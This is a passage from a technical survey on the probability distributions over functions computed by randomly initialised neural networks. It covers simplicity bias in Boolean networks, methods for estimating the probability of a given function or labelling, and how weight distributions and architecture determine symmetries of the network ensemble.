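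When the moments do not determine the distribution, the characteristic function ⟨e^(iJy)⟩ still does. It always exists, and one can estimate it by sampling networks. The first-order Edgeworth density also remains a good approximation for wide networks, because Nica and Ortmann's error bounds rely on the architecture as well as the moments. But for a deep ReLU network, showing that all correlation functions are equal does not prove that two function densities are equal, so a complete proof of a symmetry has to compare the distributions themselves.

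## Estimating how often a random network computes a given function

When a network chooses a label for each input in a finite list, the function it computes is a finite string of labels. Each function f then has a probability P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce that string, so one no longer needs a density over functions. One can estimate P(f) by drawing networks and counting how often f appears, but nearly all functions are too rare to appear in any practical sample. One therefore has to prove statements about groups of functions or approximate the small probabilities by other means.

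Much of this work uses Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ inputs and 2^(2ⁿ) functions, which gives 16 functions for n = 2 and 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) for n = 7. A network assigns 1 to an input if its real-valued output is positive and 0 otherwise.

### The two-input perceptron

A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. With two inputs and no bias, its label is 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0. The input (0, 0) always gets the label 0, so at most three inputs can get the label 1. Suppose that flipping the sign of either weight leaves the density P(θ) unchanged, so that the four combinations of signs are equally likely. If |w₁| is larger than |w₂|, they give:

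| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Inputs with label 1 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | none | 0 |
| − | + | (0, 1) | 1 |
| + | − | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2 |
| + | + | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3 |

If |w₂| is larger, the middle two rows exchange their counts. Either way, 0, 1, 2 and 3 positive labels each have probability 1/4.

This perceptron can compute only six of the 16 functions. "Always 0" and "x₁ or x₂" have probability 1/4 each. The other four have probability 1/8 each if the weights are independent with the same distribution. If both weights are normal but w₂ has three times the standard deviation of w₁, the function that copies x₁ has probability 0.051 and the one that copies x₂ has probability 0.199. These two probabilities still sum to 1/4, because the two functions are the only ones it can compute with exactly two positive labels.

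### The general theorem and its proof

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved the same result for any number of inputs. If T is the number of inputs with label 1, then

P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for t = 0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1

The proof fixes the magnitudes of the weights and varies only their signs. Let S be the set of positions where the weight is positive, and X the set of positions where the input x has a 1. Write a(·) for the sum of the magnitudes over a set. Then w·x = a(X ∩ S) − a(X ∖ S). Now let X′ contain the positions that belong to X or to S but not to both. Its sum is

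a(X′) = a(S) − w·x

so the label is 1 exactly when a(X′) < a(S). As x runs through all inputs, X′ runs through all subsets of the n positions. T is therefore the number of subsets with a smaller sum than S, which is the place of S when one ranks all subsets by their sums, counting from zero. The 2ⁿ choices of signs give 2ⁿ different sets S, each with its own place, and the symmetry of P(θ) makes them equally likely.

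The weights need not be normal or even independent, but no two subsets of them may have equal sums. Weights of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips have the required symmetry, but their subsets can have equal sums, so the rule fails. For two inputs, they give 0, 1, 2 and 3 positive labels with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 1/4. The rule also depends on coding the bits as 0 and 1. If they are coded as −1 and +1, opposite inputs get opposite labels, so every perceptron without a bias labels exactly half of its inputs 1.

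The theorem gives only the average probability of functions with the same value of T. The functions with T = t share a total probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and far fewer functions have extreme values of t than middle ones. For n = 5, "always 0" has probability 1/32, while 370 functions with 16 positive labels share another 1/32, an average of 1/11,840 each. The probability of each function within this group depends on the shape of the weight distribution. The function that copies one chosen bit has probability 1/(2⁵ × 5!) = 1/3,840 if the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, which is about three times the average. Mingard and colleagues found that its probability was about ten times the average with normal weights.

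The "entropy" in their title measures how evenly a function divides the inputs between the two labels. Entropy is a weak measure of complexity, since a function that copies one input bit is very simple but divides the inputs equally.

Biases and hidden layers make unequal divisions of the inputs between the two classes more likely. With a large random bias, a perceptron computes one of the two constant functions almost every time. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, Mingard and colleagues prove that an extra hidden layer never increases the average entropy, whatever the inputs, because correlations between the outputs for different inputs rise with depth. Two perpendicular inputs get the same label with probability 0.50 without a hidden layer, 0.60 with one and 0.76 with five. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) shows that an untrained classifier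 can assign all its inputs to one class for such reasons, and that max-pooling, the activation function and data preprocessing also affect this.

### Counting functions in a larger network

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one Boolean output. They drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ sets of parameters from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and counted how often the network computed each function. The choice of distribution had very little effect on the ranked probabilities of the functions.

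To measure complexity, they listed the labels of all 128 inputs in numerical order and compressed the resulting string with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which builds a dictionary of the patterns it meets. For a string x of length m that is not constant, the complexity is

K_LZ(x) = log₂(m) × ½[words needed for x + words needed for x reversed]

A constant string gets the value log₂(m), which is 7 here. Every function that appeared often had low complexity. The same held for other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean expression found for the function.

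The range of probabilities is partly an extrapolation. Ranked from most to least probable, the observed functions followed Zipf's law,

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) = 1/(88.7r)

where r is the rank. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, this law runs from about 10⁻² to 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is the source of the 39 orders of magnitude that Valle Pérez and colleagues report. Even 10¹⁰ draws reach only down to about 10⁻¹⁰, so they observed roughly eight of the 39. A similar extrapolation did well where the answer is known. For a seven-input perceptron with a bias, Mingard and colleagues fitted a power law to the sampled functions and used it to predict the total number the perceptron can compute. They got 7.63 billion, 91% of the true number.

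Zipf's law also implies that most draws do not produce the most common functions. The first 10⁸ ranks hold only about a fifth of the total probability, so about four-fifths of 10¹⁰ draws produce functions that are each expected to appear less than once in the sample. A single simple function is much more probable than a single complex one, but there are so many complex functions that their total probability is higher.

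Functions that appear only once in a sample of M networks are best discarded, because each gets an estimated probability of 1/M even though its true probability may be many orders of magnitude lower. For a function with probability p, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√(Mp), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p networks.

### Why a probable function should be simple

An argument from algorithmic information theory connects probability with complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f. Suppose f has probability p. At most 1/p functions are as probable as f, so in a list ranked by probability, about log₂(1/p) bits are enough to state its place. A program that can rebuild the list also needs a description of the architecture and P(θ), which takes some fixed number of bits c. Therefore K(f) is at most about log₂(1/p)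 + c, or

P(f) ≲ 2^(c − K(f))

Since no program can compute K(f) in general, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed a practical version of the bound: P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), where K̃ is a computable substitute such as K_LZ, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their samples satisfy this bound.

The bound does not prove that a network produces simple functions more often than complex ones, because a network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would satisfy it. It is also only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be improbable. For example, the function "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" has a very short description, but a perceptron cannot compute it.

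The strict form of the bound is also uninformative for small networks. A table of 128 labels takes only 128 bits, and a program that builds a network and ranks its functions is probably longer than that, so c could be larger than every K(f) in the experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the description of the network grows only logarithmically with n, while a typical function needs 2ⁿ bits. This supports the bound for large n, but at n = 7 the support for the practical version comes from the experiments.

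### Probabilities too small to sample

For a wide network, one can use the Gaussian limit instead of counting. The probability of a labelling of m inputs is then the probability that m jointly Gaussian outputs have the signs given by the labels. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, both labels are 1 with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), but there is no general formula for many inputs.

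Valle Pérez and colleagues used two approximations, the Laplace method and expectation propagation, which both replace the integral with one that has a closed form. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the most probable outputs that agree with the labels. Expectation propagation replaces each label's constraint with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors one at a time until each gives the same mean and variance as the real constraint would.

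They checked the results on ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have only 1,024 possible labellings. They drew 10⁷ networks with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units and found that the frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with those in samples from the Gaussian process. Both approximations also correlated with the network frequencies, but expectation propagation appeared to overestimate the probabilities.

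No direct check is possible for 1,000 images. The logarithms of the probabilities from the two methods differed by less than about 10%, but the probabilities themselves can still differ greatly. If the natural logarithm is −500, a 10% difference changes the probability by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Such estimates can rank labellings whose probabilities differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but they do not give accurate probabilities.

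There is one case with an exact answer for any m, which makes a useful test for an implementation. If every pair of outputs has correlation ½, one can write the outputs, up to scale, as yᵢ = zᵢ − z₀ with independent standard normal z₀, z₁, …, z_m. Label i is 1 when zᵢ exceeds z₀. All orderings of the z's are equally likely, so a particular labelling with k ones has probability

1 / [(m + 1) × (number of ways to choose k inputs from m)]

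For ten inputs, this gives a probability of 0.091 for all ones and 0.00036 for each labelling with five ones. For 1,000 inputs, the probabilities are 0.001 for all ones and 3.7 × 10⁻³⁰³ for each labelling with 500 ones. The number of ones is again uniformly distributed, as in the perceptron theorem. A ReLU network with two hidden layers comes close to this case because its outputs at perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.494.

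Two recent methods work in parameter space instead. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from one trained network and measure how far one can move in random directions before its predictions change noticeably. In D dimensions, the volume of the region within these limits is proportional to the average of rᴰ over all directions, where r is the distance to the region's edge. Using a random sample of directions gives an estimate that is correct on average but usually far too small. In 1,000 dimensions, if one direction in a thousand reaches 2% further than the rest, those directions contribute about 400,000 times as much volume as all the others together, and a sample of a hundred directions will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for doing so.

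For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a random draw lands in the region around the trained network is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The true probability of drawing a network with the same behaviour is probably higher, because the method tends to underestimate the region's probability and covers only parameter settings reachable from the trained network in a straight line without leaving the region. For example, it omits most of the copies obtained by reordering hidden units.

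In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They study image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. At each step, the algorithm proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the move with probability min(1, g/g′), where g and g′ are the current estimates for the old and new combinations. It then multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor above 1. This makes the algorithm less likely to return to combinations it has already visited many times, so it reaches rare ones. When it has visited all combinations about equally often, it reduces the factor and starts another round.

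This method can estimate tiny shares of parameter space without a Gaussian approximation. But Pakman and colleagues confined the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a narrow range of test accuracy, so they measured relative volumes within those limits, not shares of the whole parameter space. Each volume also covers a group of functions with the same accuracy, not a single function.

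### Activation, weight scale and depth

The sampling experiments of 2018 used ReLU networks. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, asked whether every architecture prefers simple functions, and found that some have almost no preference. They worked in the infinite-width limit with inputs of −1 and +1. For two inputs, any function has the form c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂, and the four coefficients of a random network are independent normal variables. Their variances are the eigenvalues of the kernel. Scaled to a total of 1, they are:

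| Network | c₀ | c₁ and c₂, each | c₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer, no biases | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ReLU, five hidden layers, no biases | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| White noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ReLU networks favour the constant term, and deeper ones favour it more. Yang and Salman found that deep networks that use the error function as their activation and have large weights approach the last row, in which all labellings are equally likely. The only preference that always holds is a weak one. Among terms with an even number of inputs, the variance of a coefficient cannot increase with the number of inputs, and the same is true among terms with an odd number.

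In tanh and error-function networks, the weight scale determines whether the network is in the "ordered" regime, where signals from different inputs converge with depth, or the "chaotic" regime, where they diverge. With very large weights, each unit acts as a step between −1 and +1. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 then have outputs with a correlation of only 0.14 after five hidden layers without biases, and they get the same label with probability 0.54. In a ReLU network of the same depth, the correlation rises to 0.94 and the probability is 0.89. The weight scale does not affect the labels of a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying all weights by a positive constant only rescales the output.

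In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared more components by evaluating random networks with two-dimensional inputs on a grid and measuring the average frequency of the resulting pattern. ReLU networks produced low frequencies at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, the frequency rose steeply with depth and weight scale. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a fixed variance, removed the effect of the weight scale. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the frequency low for all activations. Gating, where signals multiply each other, raised the frequency even for ReLU. Changing the width did not affect the frequency.

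Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by fixing the input weights of sine units so that each unit represents one frequency. Its random functions look like white noise. Their finding that depth hardly affects ReLU networks is consistent with the drift towards constant functions described above, because the frequency average leaves out the constant term and so cannot measure that drift.

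In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) adjusted a tanh network's preference for simple functions by changing the scale of its weights. The network had seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of width 40, and they drew 10⁸ sets of normally distributed weights at each of several scales σ_w between 1 and 8. At σ_w = 1, the total probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At σ_w = 8, it was concentrated on complex functions, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

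This is possible because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely as those 100 bits simpler. A typical draw can therefore be complex even when each simple function is far more likely than each complex one.

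There is now little disagreement that the preference depends on the architecture and on P(θ). Mingard and colleagues replied to Yang and Salman in 2019 that the unbiased networks lie deep in the chaotic regime, and in 2025 they used that regime themselves. Researchers still dispute how far results for seven Boolean inputs apply to larger networks. In the *Peer Review File* published with the 2025 paper, one referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection. Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learned about magnetism from equally simplified models, that the network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and so could easily overfit, and that the infinite-width Gaussian process gave very similar results. Another referee defended using a small problem that researchers can control completely.

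The paper's evidence from larger networks is weaker. The paper measures the complexity of a network's labelling of 1,000 MNIST images by how many of the images lie close to a change of label. Random tanh networks with ten layers gave much more complex labellings at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. The 20,000 draws are enough to compare typical complexities but far too few to estimate the probability of any one labelling unless it is very common. The experiment also does not test whether training finds functions in proportion to these probabilities.

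## Determining symmetries of the function density from the parameters

The perceptron theorem in the previous section holds because flipping the sign of a weight leaves P(θ) unchanged. Maiti and colleagues generalized this kind of argument into a method for finding symmetries of a function density.

An ensemble symmetry is a transformation that, when applied to every network in the ensemble, changes the individual networks but not the distribution over functions. It can act on the output, for example by replacing f with −f, or on the input, for example by replacing f(x) with f(x + c).

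### The three steps

Halverson summarizes the procedure as "Act", "Absorb" and "Invariance":

1. Apply the transformation to a network f_θ and write out the result.
2. Absorb the change into the parameters. This means finding new parameters θ′ for which the same architecture computes the transformed function at every input.
3. Check that the parameter density and measure are invariant together: P(θ′) |det(∂θ′/∂θ)| = P(θ).

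The sign flip f → −f is the shortest example. Let f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + v_N h_N(x), where the hidden units hᵢ can be anything, including deep networks. Then −f is the same network with output weights −v. The map v → −v has a Jacobian determinant of absolute value 1, so the flip is a symmetry of the function density whenever v and −v have the same density. If there is an output bias, its distribution would also need to be symmetric about zero. All odd correlation functions then vanish, because each one equals its own negative.

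### Rotating the outputs

Suppose a network has D outputs and ends in a linear layer,

f_a(x) = Σⱼ W_aj hⱼ(x) + b_a

where a runs from 1 to D and all outputs share the N hidden units hⱼ. A rotation R replaces the output vector f with Rf. For D = 2 and an angle of 45 degrees, the new outputs are (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Since R(Wh + b) = (RW)h + Rb, the new parameters are W′ = RW and b′ = Rb. The parameters of the hidden units stay as they are.

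For the third step, R multiplies each of the N columns of W and also the vector b, so the determinant is (det R)^(N+1), which is 1 for a rotation. Maiti and colleagues print the exponent as 2, which makes no difference for rotations but would give the wrong factor for a change of scale. If the weights are independent and normal with mean zero and a common variance, their density depends only on the sum of all W_aj², which a rotation preserves. The same is true of the biases, whose variance can be different. The function density therefore has exact rotation symmetry at every width and depth, for any nonlinearity in the hidden layers. The argument also covers reflections, because only the absolute value of the determinant matters.

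Rotational symmetry of the outputs requires a linear last layer. A softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities, breaks this symmetry because a rotation can make a probability negative. Reordering the classes is still a symmetry.

Maiti and colleagues extend the result to complex outputs, with unitary matrices in place of rotations. The simplest suitable weights have independent normal real and imaginary parts with equal variance. Multiplying all outputs by a common phase is then a symmetry, so a correlation function vanishes unless it contains equal numbers of outputs and complex-conjugated outputs. Complex inputs and quaternion outputs work the same way.

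### Rotating the inputs

The network can be written as f(x) = g(Wx + a), where W and a are the weights and biases of the first layer and g is the rest of the network. Then f(Rx) = g((WR)x + a), so rotating the input by R is equivalent to replacing W with W′ = WR. This rotates each row of W, which holds the weights of one first-layer unit. Independent normal weights with equal variance again have an invariant density, and the biases can have any distribution that does not depend on W. This symmetry is why the ReLU kernels calculated earlier depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them.

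The second step is impossible in some architectures. For example, a general rotation of the vector of pixel values in an image mixes distant pixels. Changing the small filters of a convolutional layer cannot reproduce this mixing, so no θ′ gives the same result.

Reusing weights can also break a symmetry. An autoencoder with tied weights, f(x) = Wᵀσ(Wx), uses the same matrix twice. If W′ = WR for a rotation R, then f(Rx) = R W′ᵀσ(W′x), with an extra factor R in front. Rotating the input alone is therefore not a symmetry of this ensemble, but rotating the input and then rotating the output back is. For example, for one ReLU unit with standard normal weights and an input x of length 1, the average of x·f(x) is ½, but the average of x·f(Rx) is 0 if R turns x by 90 degrees.

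### Translations

A translation replaces f(x) with f(x + c), using the same vector c for every input. In the first layer, W(x + c) + a = Wx + (a + Wc), so the new bias a′ = a + Wc absorbs the translation. The third step then fails for every ordinary bias distribution. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (Ferko, Frank and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias density would have to be constant in every direction, and such a density has no finite integral. With normal biases, the failure is visible in the output variance. For one hidden layer of ReLU units with C_w = 1, standard normal weights and biases, and no output bias, the variance is ½(|x|² + 1), which is 0.5 at the origin and 5 at a distance of 3 from it.

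Periodic units avoid the problem. The function cos(w·x + a) does not change when a increases by 2π, so we can treat a as a point on a circle, where a uniform density exists. If a is uniform between −π and π for every value of w, then a + w·c is also uniform modulo 2π. Each unit's phase shifts by a different amount, but the phases are independent, so their joint distribution stays the same. This result depends on the range of a. If a were uniform between −4 and 4 and w were a one-dimensional standard normal, the mean square of a unit would be 0.56 at x = 0 and 0.50 far from the origin.

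*Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons* combines translation and rotation symmetry. It multiplies each cosine by a factor F(w), which can be chosen to set the kernel. If F and the density of w depend only on the length of w, the ensemble has both symmetries. Cos-net is the case F = 1 and has both at every width. Gauss-net has the same kernel as cos-net but has translation symmetry only at infinite width, because at finite width its C₄ changes when all inputs shift by the same amount.

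For other nonlinearities, Maiti and colleagues place a "T-layer" in front of the network:

T(x) = (Wx mod 1) + b

Here W is a fixed matrix and each component of b is uniform on a circle of circumference 1. Translating the input by c adds Wc to b, and the sum is still uniform. Placing a network after the T-layer preserves the symmetry if that network's parameters are independent of b. The addition is on the circle, so a program must reduce the sum modulo 1 again. Otherwise, a component of T would average 0.5 where that component of Wx is an integer and 1 where it is halfway between integers.

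A drawback of the T-layer is that its output jumps from 1 to 0 at certain inputs, so the resulting functions are usually discontinuous. They can also be periodic. For example, with one-dimensional inputs and the single weight W = 0.1, every function in the ensemble has a period of 10.

These translations add a fixed vector to the input and do not move the content of an image. Maiti and colleagues treat a one-pixel shift as a special case in which c depends on the image. However, the symmetry requires the same c at all inputs, so it does not apply to the joint distribution of the outputs at two shifted images. If the shift wraps around at the edges, it only reorders the input coordinates, which preserves lengths and angles. A fully connected network with independent normal first-layer weights of equal variance is therefore symmetric under such shifts without a T-layer.

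### The 2021 theorem and a direct proof

Maiti and colleagues state their result in terms of correlation functions. Let f′ be the transformed network, and suppose that

⟨f(x₁) … f(xₙ)⟩ = ⟨f′(x₁) … f′(xₙ)⟩

for every n and all inputs. Absorption provides this equality, because changing variables from θ to θ′ in the parameter integral turns one side into the other. The theorem concludes that the product Df P[f] is invariant, where P[f] is the function density and Df is the volume element in the space of functions. It adds that P[f] itself is invariant unless changes in the two factors cancel. Maiti and colleagues call such a cancellation a Green–Schwarz mechanism, after an effect in string theory, and set it aside.

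The one-output function f(x) = e^(wx), with w standard normal, shows this kind of cancellation. Replacing f with 1/f replaces w with −w, so it is an ensemble symmetry. Yet the density of the output at x = 1 is 0.157 at y = 2 and 0.627 at y = ½. The map from y to 1/y stretches small intervals around ½ by a factor of 4, which offsets the difference in density. Output rotations and reflections preserve volume on any finite set of inputs, so the density itself is invariant under them.

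The theorem also assumes that the correlation functions determine the distribution. The proof in the paper's appendix goes in the opposite direction, deriving invariant correlation functions from an invariant density. As the example of deep ReLU networks showed, different distributions can have the same correlation functions.

The exponential network gives a counterexample. Suppose w instead has density φ(w)(1 + sin 2πw), where φ is the standard normal density. For every integer m, the average of e^(mw) is still e^(m²/2), because the sine term contributes nothing. All correlation functions of f and 1/f therefore agree on integer inputs. But w is positive with probability 0.565, so f(1) exceeds 1 with that probability, while 1/f(1) exceeds 1 with probability 0.435. The symmetry therefore fails even though the theorem's condition holds on these inputs.

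A direct proof needs neither assumption. Suppose the transformation turns f_θ into f_θ′ for every θ, and θ′ has the same distribution as θ. Then for any set A of functions,

P(f′ ∈ A) = P(f_θ′ ∈ A) = P(f_θ ∈ A)

The first equality is the absorption step, and the second holds because θ and θ′ have the same distribution. Since A can be any set, f and f′ have the same distribution over functions. This proof does not require a function density, an action or finite moments. It applies to output weights of +1 or −1, which have no ordinary density, and to last-layer weights from a multivariate Cauchy distribution, which produce outputs with rotation symmetry but no kernel.

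The condition on θ′ depends only on the product of the parameter density and the determinant from step 3. Ferko and colleagues explain that how a change is split between these two factors depends on how one parameterizes the network, since one can rewrite the parameters as functions of uniform random numbers, whose density is constant.

Passing the check proves a symmetry, but a change that fails it may still be a symmetry. For example, if f(x) = vux, with v standard normal and u normal with mean 1, absorbing a sign flip into u fails the third step, but absorbing it into v passes. It is therefore worth trying every set of parameters that could absorb the change.

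The parameter density can also lack invariance under a transformation that leaves every function unchanged. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through inner products of queries and keys, so rotating both matrices together does not change the output. Ferko and colleagues show that this redundancy does not constrain the correlation functions, whether or not P(θ) is invariant under the rotation. Showing that an ensemble lacks a symmetry requires an average that changes under the transformation.

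### A rotation symmetry that appears only at infinite width

Suppose the last-layer weights are independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, so that each has variance 1. Each hidden unit's weights to two outputs then form a random point in a square. A 45-degree rotation R turns this square onto its corner, so RW and W have different distributions and the third step fails.

To see whether the functions differ too, take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, standard normal hidden weights, no biases and an input of length 1. Its two outputs are f_a = (1/√N) Σⱼ W_aj hⱼ, with ⟨h²⟩ = ½ and ⟨h⁴⟩ = 3/2. The uniform weights have ⟨W⁴⟩ = 9/5. Counting terms as for the four-point function at finite width gives

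⟨f₁⁴⟩ = (1/N)(9/5)(3/2) + 3(1 − 1/N)(1/4) = 0.75 + 1.95/N

⟨f₁²f₂²⟩ = (1/N)(3/2) + (1 − 1/N)(1/4) = 0.25 + 1.25/N

After a rotation by 45 degrees, one of the outputs is (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The average of its fourth power is ½⟨f₁⁴⟩ + (3/2)⟨f₁²f₂²⟩, because the terms with odd powers average to zero. This equals ⟨f₁⁴⟩ only if ⟨f₁⁴⟩ = 3⟨f₁²f₂²⟩. For the uniform weights,

⟨f₁⁴⟩ − 3⟨f₁²f₂²⟩ = −1.8/N

For normal weights, ⟨W⁴⟩ is 3 and the difference is zero at every width. The kurtosis shows how the outputs depend on direction:

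| Width N | f₁, uniform weights | (f₁ + f₂)/√2, uniform weights | Either output, normal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 4.14 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3.078 | 3.114 | 3.15 |

With either distribution, ⟨f_a(x)f_b(y)⟩ is K(x, y) if a = b and zero otherwise, at every width, so the broken symmetry cannot be detected from the two-point functions. At infinite width, the outputs are independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel, so their joint distribution is symmetric under all rotations. At finite width, uniform weights preserve only the symmetries of the square, such as flipping the sign of one output, swapping the two outputs and rotating by 90 degrees.

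Infinite width does not restore the symmetry when the uniform weights are in the first layer, because the kernel depends on their distribution. With two-dimensional inputs, ReLU units and C_w = 1, the kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 3/16 = 0.1875. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees changes it to 0.125. With normal weights, it is 0.159 in both cases.

*Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher, 2017) proves a limit in the input dimension rather than the width. If the first-layer weights are independent with mean zero and a finite third absolute moment, the ReLU kernel approaches the one for normal weights as the input dimension grows, provided that no small group of coordinates dominates the inputs. Inputs with a single nonzero coordinate violate this condition. For two different inputs of this kind with length 1, uniform weights give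 a kernel value of 0.1875 in any dimension.

### Why independent weights must be normal

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights from one hidden unit to two outputs. If they are independent, their joint density is a product p₁(w₁)p₂(w₂). If it is also rotation symmetric, it depends only on w₁² + w₂². Taking logarithms,

L(w₁² + w₂²) = log p₁(w₁) + log p₂(w₂)

for some function L. A continuous function of a sum can split into two separate parts like this only if it is linear. The logarithm of the density is therefore a constant minus a multiple of w₁² + w₂², which makes both weights normal with mean zero and equal variance. Repeating the argument with characteristic functions covers distributions without a density. The variance can differ from one hidden unit to another, but not from one output to another.

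This leaves open whether the functions could be symmetric when the weights are not. In the ReLU network above, if the last-layer weights are independent and identically distributed with finite moments, the functions can be symmetric only if these weights are too. Suppose the moments of these weights below order n match those of a normal distribution. Rotation symmetry fixes the ratio between ⟨f₁ⁿ⟩ and ⟨f₁ⁿ⁻²f₂²⟩. Of these two, only ⟨f₁ⁿ⟩ involves the n-th moment of the weights, through the terms in which all n factors come from the same hidden unit. The n-th moment must therefore also match that of the normal distribution, and the same argument applies to each higher moment in turn.

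Many more weight distributions have the symmetry if the weights can be dependent. For example, each hidden unit can have weights w₁ = √2 cos φ and w₂ = √2 sin φ, with its own angle φ drawn uniformly. Both weights have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, but neither is normal and each determines the size of the other. In the same ReLU network, ⟨f₁⁴⟩ = 0.75 + 1.5/N and ⟨f₁²f₂²⟩ = 0.25 + 0.5/N. The first is exactly three times the second at every width, as the symmetry requires.

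Maiti and colleagues give an example in which all last-layer weights depend on each other, with a density proportional to

exp[−ΣW²/(2σ²) − λ(ΣW²)²]

where the sums run over every entry of W. The density is a function of ΣW² alone, so it is rotation symmetric for any λ ≥ 0, but the weights are independent only for λ = 0. Ferko and colleagues describe a broader class. A density for the last layer is suitable if it depends on W and b only through WᵀW, Wᵀb and the length of b. For input rotations, it is enough that the density of the first-layer weights depends only on the inner products between the rows of W.

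For ReLU networks, rotation symmetry of the first-layer weights determines the kernel up to scale. Tsuchida and colleagues proved that every rotation-symmetric distribution with finite variance gives the same kernel as normal weights of the same variance. This includes the multivariate t-distribution, whose components are uncorrelated but dependent. A ReLU unit's output is proportional to the length r of its weight vector, so the kernel depends on r only through ⟨r²⟩. The four-point function involves ⟨r⁴⟩, so it differs between these distributions.

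*Symmetries via Duality* (Halverson, 2021) calls the central results obvious for independent parameters in the Gaussian limit. The parameter-space argument extends them to every width and to some dependent parameters. For example, multiplying all last-layer weights by the same random factor prevents the outputs from becoming Gaussian at infinite width but preserves their rotation symmetry.

### Ensemble symmetry and equivariance

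An individual network need not have the symmetries of its ensemble. Consider f(x) = v max(u·x, 0) with two-dimensional inputs and standard normal parameters, and suppose one draw gives v = 0.5 and u = (1, 2). The output is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so rotating an input by 90 degrees can change this network's output. Rotating all inputs by this angle gives another network in the ensemble, with u′ = (2, −1). Since u and u′ have the same length, the two networks have the same probability density.

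Equivariance is a property of a single network f, meaning that f(Rx) = ρ(R)f(x) for every input x, where ρ(R) is the output transformation corresponding to the input transformation R. If ρ(R) changes nothing, the network is invariant. An architecture with built-in equivariance gives an equivariant network for every setting of its parameters.

An invariant network gives identical outputs at an input and its rotated copy, whereas an ensemble symmetry only gives these outputs the same distribution. In the infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer discussed earlier, normally distributed weights make the ensemble exactly symmetric under rotation, but the outputs at perpendicular inputs have a correlation of only 0.32.

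Equivariance also does not imply that the ensemble is symmetric under the input transformation alone. A convolutional layer whose edges wrap around is equivariant, because shifting the image shifts the output map. Without biases, an image that is bright on the left and zero elsewhere produces a response only near the left. Shifting the image to the right moves the response to the right in every network, so the distribution of the output map changes. Halverson notes that equivariance converts a transformation of the input into one of the output, so for the ensemble to be symmetric under the input transformation, it must also be symmetric under that output transformation.

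A symmetric parameter density can favour draws that each pick out a direction, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons* gives one hidden unit a vector of output weights a with density proportional to exp[−(a·a − r²)²/(2σ²)]. The most probable vectors form a sphere of radius r in output space, each pointing in a different direction. Correlation functions average over all directions, so they are rotation symmetric, but fluctuations around any one of the most probable networks are not.

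### How symmetries constrain correlation functions and the action

If flipping the sign of each output separately is a symmetry, a correlation function vanishes whenever any output appears in it an odd number of times. Rotation symmetry between outputs is more restrictive. Ferko and colleagues show that the two-point function must have the form

⟨f_a(x)f_b(y)⟩ = δ_ab g(x, y)

where δ_ab is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. Ten outputs then need one function g instead of a 10 × 10 table of functions. With exactly two outputs, rotations alone would also allow a term that changes sign when a and b are exchanged, but reflections rule it out. With reflections included, the four-point function is

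δ_ab δ_cd A + δ_ac δ_bd B + δ_ad δ_bc C

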